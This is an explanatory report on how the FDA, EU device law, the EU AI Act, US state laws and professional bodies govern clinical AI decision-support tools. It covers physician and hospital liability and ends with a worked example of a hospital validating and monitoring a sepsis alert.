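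After an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024, the device industry group AdvaMed said the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated routes to market (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*).

*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA was still planning a policy two weeks after comments closed on 19 October. Covington's comparison with earlier AI policy suggests a long wait. The FDA published a discussion paper on machine learning in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance documents followed years later. In the meantime, the FDA set much of its policy through individual clearances.

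### Clinical evaluation in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 starts from clinical evidence for the device itself, whereas a US 510(k) review starts from the device's similarity to another product. The EU regulation also has no exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can check. In 2017, under the previous rules, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a program that uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses is a medical device. In the United States, a similar program could qualify as non-device clinical decision support (CDS).

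The regulation classifies software that informs diagnosis or treatment by the harm that the resulting decisions could cause.

| Class | Possible harm from the decision |
|---|---|
| IIa | Anything less serious than the harms below |
| IIb | A serious deterioration in health, or surgery |
| III | Death or an irreversible deterioration in health |

A sepsis alert could fall into class IIb or III, depending on how much weight the assessor gives to staff also monitoring the patient. For classes IIa, IIb and III, the company needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed revisions to the EU Medical Device Regulation, including its rule for classifying software.

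The company must carry out a clinical evaluation and show "sufficient clinical evidence", meaning enough data of good enough quality to judge whether the device is safe and achieves its intended clinical benefit. The regulation defines that benefit as a positive effect on a person's health, measured by outcomes relevant to patients, including diagnostic outcomes, or on patient management or public health. A device can therefore meet the definition by improving diagnosis, without evidence that patients live longer or recover faster.

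EU guidance on software divides the evaluation into the same three parts as the document that the FDA withdrew in January. For class IIa and IIb devices, the company proposes and justifies how much evidence is enough, and the evidence can include retrospective studies. Class III devices normally need a clinical investigation, which is a study in people. There are exceptions, including for a device equivalent to one already on the market, but equivalence is harder to show in Europe. The comparison covers the software's algorithms, and a company that relies on a competitor's device for a class III product needs a contract giving it full access to the competitor's technical file, which few competitors have a reason to grant.

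European rules also require follow-up after sale more routinely than US rules do. The company must plan how it will keep collecting clinical data, or justify not doing so, and use the results to update its evaluation. It must update its safety report at least every two years for class IIa devices and every year for classes IIb and III. This resembles the monitoring in the FDA's proposed trade, but Europe requires it in addition to the evidence needed before sale.

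It is hard to tell whether the stricter wording produces better evidence, because the regulation requires a public summary of clinical performance only for class III and implantable devices. For most decision-support software, the detailed evaluation stays with the company and its notified body, so researchers can't easily repeat in Europe the count that Abulibdeh and colleagues made from the FDA's public files.

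## What must physicians and hospitals do when they use these tools?

Device law deals mainly with the company that makes a tool. Once a hospital has installed it, someone there has to choose the threshold, train the staff, notice when the tool goes wrong and stop it. The European Union has made these tasks legal duties but has postponed when they take effect. In the United States, a hospital has to work out its duties from federal rules, state laws, professional guidance and the threat of lawsuits.

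### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that an AI medical device is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for the vast majority of AI devices. The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, who makes the system, and the deployer, who uses it. For a clinical tool, the deployer is usually the hospital.

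Article 14 is about design. The maker must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, through features in the software or through measures the hospital is told to take. Mishcon de Reya, another law firm, reproduces the list of what those people must be able to do:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
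- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar

All five items concern what a person can do. A company could largely meet them with a paragraph about automation bias and a well-placed button, but the experiments on wrong advice suggest that knowing about automation bias only partly protects physicians. Because the article requires oversight to be effective, an assessor could reasonably ask for a test with planted errors. However, the article sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

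Article 26 is about use. The table takes its main duties from the European Commission's *Article 26* and applies them to a sepsis alert.

| The hospital must | For example |
|---|---|
| Follow the maker's instructions | Not run a model for adults on children |
| Give oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it | Name a physician who can change or stop the alert, and free some of her time for it |
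| Make sure that input data it controls are relevant and representative | Repair a laboratory feed that delivers results late |
| Monitor the system, and suspend it and report without undue delay if it may present a risk | Turn the alert off when it stops flagging patients on one ward |
| Report a serious incident immediately, to the maker first | Report a death that followed a failure of the alert |
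| Keep the system's logs for at least six months | Store every score and alert with its time |
| Tell staff before they become subject to the system at work | Warn nurses that the log records how fast they respond |

Hospitals can still organise oversight as they choose. The word "support" may prove the most useful in the article, because an overloaded physician can cite it when asking for time to carry out that oversight.

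Article 26's duty to inform people covers only the uses listed in an annex to the Act. The annex includes systems for triaging emergency patients but not diagnostic software in general, so Article 26 gives most patients no right to know about the tool.

### Postponed to August 2028

Neither article applies to medical devices yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, postponed the date for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For the uses in the annex, including emergency triage, the new date is 2 December 2027. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

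Some tools will be exempt for longer. If a company puts a model of its system on the market before the deadline, the high-risk duties apply to that system only after a significant change to its design. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) points out that selling a single unit in time is enough to exempt later units of the same type. For example, if a company first sells a sepsis alert in March 2028 and doesn't change the design, a private hospital could install it in 2031 without taking on the duties in Article 26. For systems intended for public authorities, which may include many public hospitals, makers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. Software changes often, so companies and regulators will probably argue about which updates count as significant, and in particular whether retraining on a hospital's own records does.

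Hospitals already have a weaker duty, in force since February 2025, to address their staff's "AI literacy", meaning the knowledge needed to use AI sensibly. After the amendment, they must take measures to support it, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

Besides a delay, MedTech Europe (2026), the device makers' trade association, wanted the AI requirements moved into device law so that companies would follow one set of rules. Lawmakers made this change for machinery but not for medical devices, which stay under both laws. They did tell the Commission to identify, by August 2027, where device law already gives equal protection, so that it can limit the overlapping requirements. The Commission may limit Article 14 in this way, but not Article 26.

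In December 2025 the Commission separately proposed a revision of the Medical Device Regulation that could undo this arrangement. According to Taylor Wessing, the revision would make device law the main framework, and the AI Act would apply to devices only to a limited extent. It would move medical devices to the part of the AI Act that now covers machinery, where neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies directly. In March the proposal was still awaiting Parliament's decision, according to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026).

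This might matter little for Article 14, since the Commission could write similar design requirements into device law. It must do so for machinery, but the amending regulation's list of AI Act provisions to carry over omits Article 26. If medical devices followed the same pattern, hospitals would lose their duties under the Act while makers kept similar ones under device law. The hospitals' duties are harder to replace because device law has few rules on how hospitals should use the devices they buy.

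### Federal duties in the United States

The FDA regulates devices but largely leaves the practice of medicine to the states, so it seldom tells physicians how to use a tool. However, if a device may have contributed to a death, the hospital must tell the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. For a serious injury, it must tell the manufacturer.

A non-discrimination rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act governs the use of these tools more directly. It applies to health care providers that receive federal funds, including almost every hospital, and covers any "patient care decision support tool", automated or not. Since 1 May 2025, providers have had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each. In October 2025 a federal court struck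 down the wider regulation's provisions on gender identity but left these duties in place.

COMPOSER, the San Diego sepsis alert, uses age and sex, so a hospital would have to put it on the list. Age affects the risk of sepsis, so that doesn't make the alert discriminatory. Searching for such inputs can also miss the worst cases. The cost-based program that enrolled too few Black patients did not use race, but Black patients had lower costs than other patients who were equally ill. The rule's general ban on discrimination would still apply to such a program, but a hospital that checked only the list of inputs would miss the problem. Comparing results between groups of patients would be more reliable.

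To make that comparison, hospitals need information from vendors. A federal rule that took effect in January 2025 requires companies with certified health-record systems to let users see 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, including its inputs, its intended use, how the company tested it and how well it performed. Hospitals don't have to read them. In December 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed dropping this "model card" requirement as part of a deregulation programme. If it does, hospitals will still have to look for discrimination, but they will lose their right to some of the evidence and will have to ask for it in their contracts.

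### State laws on treatment and on insurance

States have gone further, mostly by requiring a clinician's review or a notice to the patient. Some of these laws cover treatment, and others cover insurers' decisions about whether to pay for it.

| Law | In force | Applies to | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | January 2025 | Clinics and hospitals that send AI-written messages about a patient's health | A notice that AI wrote the message, and a way to reach a person, unless a licensed provider has reviewed it |
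| Texas SB 1188 | September 2025 | Practitioners who use AI for diagnosis or treatment suggestions | Review of the records AI creates, and disclosure to the patient |
| Texas HB 149 | January 2026 | Providers who use AI in treatment | Disclosure by the first day of treatment, or as soon as possible in an emergency |
| Illinois HB 1806 | August 2025 | Psychotherapy | No independent therapeutic decisions by AI; a licensed professional must approve any treatment plan it drafts |
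| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | Health insurers | Only a licensed professional may deny care as medically unnecessary |
| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | Reviewers working for insurers | AI may not make a denial, even in part |

The two insurance laws are strict only about denials, and they don't cover sepsis alerts. In California, software can still approve a claim without a doctor, since a patient is unlikely to object to a quick approval.

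California's law on messages doesn't require telling patients that AI wrote a message if a doctor has read and approved it. This is sensible if the doctor reads carefully, but if she approves 40 drafts in ten minutes, patients lose the notice and get very little review in return. The Texas laws avoid this problem by requiring disclosure whether or not anyone reviews the output, though a general notice among the admission papers won't help a patient judge a particular diagnosis.

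A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. An executive order cannot repeal state laws by itself, so a hospital would be unwise to stop complying with them because of this one.

### What professional bodies expect

Professional guidance covers much more of a hospital's daily work than these statutes do, but most of it is voluntary. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. Hospitals do not have to follow it to be accredited.

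The two organisations advise hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool and on whom, and then to validate it in the setting where they will use it. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews from May 2026, explains that permission to sell a tool is not enough evidence that it is safe or fair in a particular hospital, because the vendor's documents may not cover the relevant patient groups or show how the tool fits the work there.

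The Joint Commission and the Coalition want staff to learn about the particular tools they use as well as about AI in general. The World Health Organization, in guidance on generative models first published in 2024, says training should also cover automation bias. The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline US physicians, says in its 2024 policy that a physician who uses AI remains responsible for the care and should be able to give reasons for following or rejecting the advice. That is a fair demand for a treatment plan the physician has time to study, but it is much harder to meet for a risk score with no stated reasons.

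The AMA, the Joint Commission and the WHO all favour monitoring these tools. The AMA tells health systems to make a named executive accountable and to set up a process for overseeing each tool after launch. The Joint Commission's guidance also encourages hospitals to report AI-related safety events confidentially to outside organisations, so that hospitals can learn from each other's failures. The WHO wants independent audits of generative models that governments or health systems use on a large scale.

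The power to switch a tool off receives less attention than the decision to buy it. Under the WHO's 2021 ethics guidance, institutions need a process for dealing with a tool that doesn't work, which may lead them to stop using it.

### Does anyone keep watching after launch?

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of deployed clinical AI. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to oversee the tool after launch. The reviewers offer a six-point checklist to address this.

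Yesil overstates the finding in concluding that human oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live", because in most deployments a clinician still decides about each patient. None of the 12 studies included a description of anyone monitoring the tool itself, for example by checking each month whether its alerts were still accurate. But Yesil doesn't identify the review, and some deployments may have had monitoring that the researchers didn't report, especially if they wrote up the study soon after launch. The sample is also small. Even if researchers reported formal oversight in 22% of all such deployments, a random sample of 12 would include none of these about one time in 20.

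Other evidence supports the same conclusion, though less dramatically. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* reviewed 50 studies, only 12 of which involved live or prospective use. Four studies reported override rates, and clinicians overrode between 12% and 38% of alerts. *From Algorithm to Bedside* states that hospitals never systematically re-evaluate most of the clinical AI they deploy, and that monitoring is rarely funded and even more rarely mandatory.

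In a 2023 survey that Nong and colleagues analysed in *Health Affairs*, 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of the hospitals that did, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested for bias. Hospitals reported this themselves, and could answer yes after testing one model once. So roughly four in ten hospitals with predictive models had not taken even the first step that the Joint Commission now recommends.

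Monitoring is difficult partly because the guidance includes no instructions for acting on the results. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* argues that the case for monitoring has been made, and that researchers now need to find out which measurements should trigger action and how to check calibration when the true diagnosis comes late or is known in only a few cases.

### Who is liable?

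*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) describes an "accountability vacuum" around clinical AI, in which nobody has clearly assigned the work of validating, monitoring and correcting a tool, or the people assigned to it don't do it. The law can still apply, and after an injury a court has to decide who is responsible.

A patient who sues a physician in the United States generally has to show that the care fell below the accepted standard and that this caused the harm. Price, Gerke and Cohen concluded in 2019 that because this standard depends on what competent physicians do, an AI tool's advice matters less than whether the treatment was an accepted one.

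| | Physician follows the advice | Physician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice matches accepted care | Low risk, even if the patient does badly | High risk if the patient is harmed, with the ignored advice on record |
| The advice departs from accepted care | High risk if the patient is harmed | Low risk, even if the advice would have worked better |

The safest course for a physician is therefore to use AI to confirm accepted care and to ignore it when it suggests anything else. This protects patients from bad advice but also discards good advice when the software might improve on current practice. The table will change as practice changes. Once most emergency departments use a reliable sepsis alert, a physician who works without one may be falling below the standard of care.

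Jurors may not follow this logic exactly. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked about 2,000 US adults to judge physicians in invented cases where the patient was harmed. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged physicians who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When the AI had recommended unusual care, rejecting it and giving standard care did not protect physicians in a similar way. A physician who gives standard care, as the law seems to require, can therefore still look careless to a jury for rejecting the AI's advice.

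Hospitals can also be liable for their employees' negligence and for their own failures in choosing or maintaining equipment. If a broken laboratory feed stops alerts for a week, it would be odd to blame the doctor who never received one.

Suing the developer is harder. US courts have not settled whether software counts as a product under product liability law. Manufacturers can also argue that they need only warn the physician, who is then responsible for the patient, and a vendor's contract may require the hospital to cover the vendor's losses. Keeping a physician in the loop can therefore move liability away from the company even when the physician had no realistic way to detect the error. Most AI devices have 510(k) clearance, which generally doesn't protect a company from state lawsuits, though premarket approval often does.

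The EU is making product liability claims easier. Its new directive expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for a patient to prove one and the patient shows that a defect is likely.

In October 2026 comments to the FDA, reported by Vaidya, provider groups argued that developers should be held responsible for generative AI devices. The FDA could require more testing and monitoring from developers, but it does not decide malpractice cases, which mostly go through state courts. Even if the FDA did everything the groups asked, a physician could still be sued for following bad advice from a device, though better test results might help a jury decide who was at fault.

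A few days later, the AMA divided responsibility more widely, in a brief that holds physicians, developers and health care organisations each accountable for their own part (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The AMA has long argued that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know about a risk and reduce it, and that developers of autonomous tools should accept liability for the tools' failures. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the FDA to keep clinician oversight central to its rules.

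Dividing responsibility by who could have prevented the error seems right. Only the developer can find out that a language model invents drug doses once in 1,000 answers, and making physicians pay for those errors would give the developer little reason to fix them. But a developer can't stop a hospital from running an outdated version, or make a doctor look at a patient who is obviously getting worse. If developers paid for every error, they would charge more for tools or withdraw them, and hospitals would have less reason to monitor. This division works only if someone can reconstruct what happened, which requires a record of the software version, the inputs, the output, and what the clinician saw and did.

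### Adopting a sepsis alert, step by step

Suppose a hospital with 20,000 emergency visits a year, 800 of them involving sepsis, is considering a commercial sepsis alert. The figures in this example are invented but are in the range of the real results described earlier.

Before collecting any data, the hospital makes a physician and a nurse responsible for the alert and records that its purpose is to warn of sepsis before staff suspect it. It asks the vendor for proof of FDA authorisation, since the agency treats sepsis alerts as devices, and for test results in similar patients. It adds the alert to its section 1557 list if age or sex is an input. In Texas, it also arranges to tell patients about the alert. The contract should give the hospital its own logs, notice of every update and the right to switch the alert off without penalty.

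Analysts run the alert on last year's records at three thresholds. They separately count the warnings that came before anyone had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, because staff could have learned something new only from those.

| Threshold | Sepsis cases flagged | False alarms | Alerts per day | Early warnings per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 560 | 2,880 | 9.4 | 200 |
| Middle | 480 | 1,536 | 5.5 | 160 |
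| High | 360 | 768 | 3.1 | 100 |

If each alert takes ten minutes of staff time, the middle threshold takes about two hours for every early warning. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one adds 888 alerts and 60 early warnings, or about two and a half hours per additional warning. Moving to the low threshold adds another 1,424 alerts but only 40 more early warnings, or about six hours per additional warning. The hospital chooses the middle threshold, though a hospital with more nurses might reasonably choose the low one.

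Over a three-month silent trial, the hospital expects about 504 alerts. If it gets 700, it looks for the cause before going further. With about 200 sepsis cases, it can estimate a sensitivity of 60% to within about 7 percentage points. For a patient group with only 40 cases, the margin is 15 points, so the hospital could miss a serious difference between groups. It should pool its results with other hospitals' before concluding that the alert works equally well for everyone.

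**Limited launch.** One unit uses the alert for eight weeks. Staff learn what it misses as well as what it catches. At this threshold, four in ten sepsis patients never trigger it, so the absence of an alert doesn't rule out sepsis. The owners read every reply and ask nurses why they dismissed alerts. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes a similar approach in an English hospital trust, which studied disagreements between clinicians and fracture-detection software and used the problems it found to write a checklist for later projects. Nobody has independently validated that checklist.

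In the wider launch, the hospital adds the other units in random order and compares how quickly patients receive antibiotics. It can't expect to detect a change in deaths, because with 400 sepsis patients in each group, mortality would have to fall from 15% to below 9% for it to have a good chance of doing so. For evidence on deaths, it has to join a larger trial or rely on the results of one run elsewhere.

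*From principles to practice* (Ko, 2026) lists calibration, thresholds, drift and alert burden among the things to control in predictive tools. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* adds missing values and override rates. The hospital should list these in a short monitoring table and agree on the limits before launch, when nobody yet has a result to defend.

| Measure | Expected | Limit | Response |
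|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per month | 168 | Below 125 or above 210 | Check inputs and software version within a week |
| Sepsis cases flagged, each quarter | 60% | Below 50% | Review the missed cases and decide whether to suspend |
| Alerts answered within 30 minutes | 90% | Below 75% | Ask staff why, and reconsider the threshold |
| Visits with missing or late inputs | 2% | Above 5% | Repair the data feed, and suspend the alert if this takes more than a day |

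Chance alone would rarely push the first two measures past their limits. Checking sensitivity every month would be less useful, because 67 cases are too few to distinguish a real decline from chance. The owners also review a random sample of charts each quarter, including those of patients with no alert. They keep the logs for longer than the six months in Article 26, because six months is too short to compare one winter with the next.

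The sepsis alert can fail at any hour, so the nurse in charge of a unit needs the authority to stop it there and a telephone number for someone who can stop it everywhere. While it is off, staff check patients for sepsis by hand, which they should practise occasionally when the alert is working. After a fault or a vendor's update, the alert runs silently again until its results are back within the limits.
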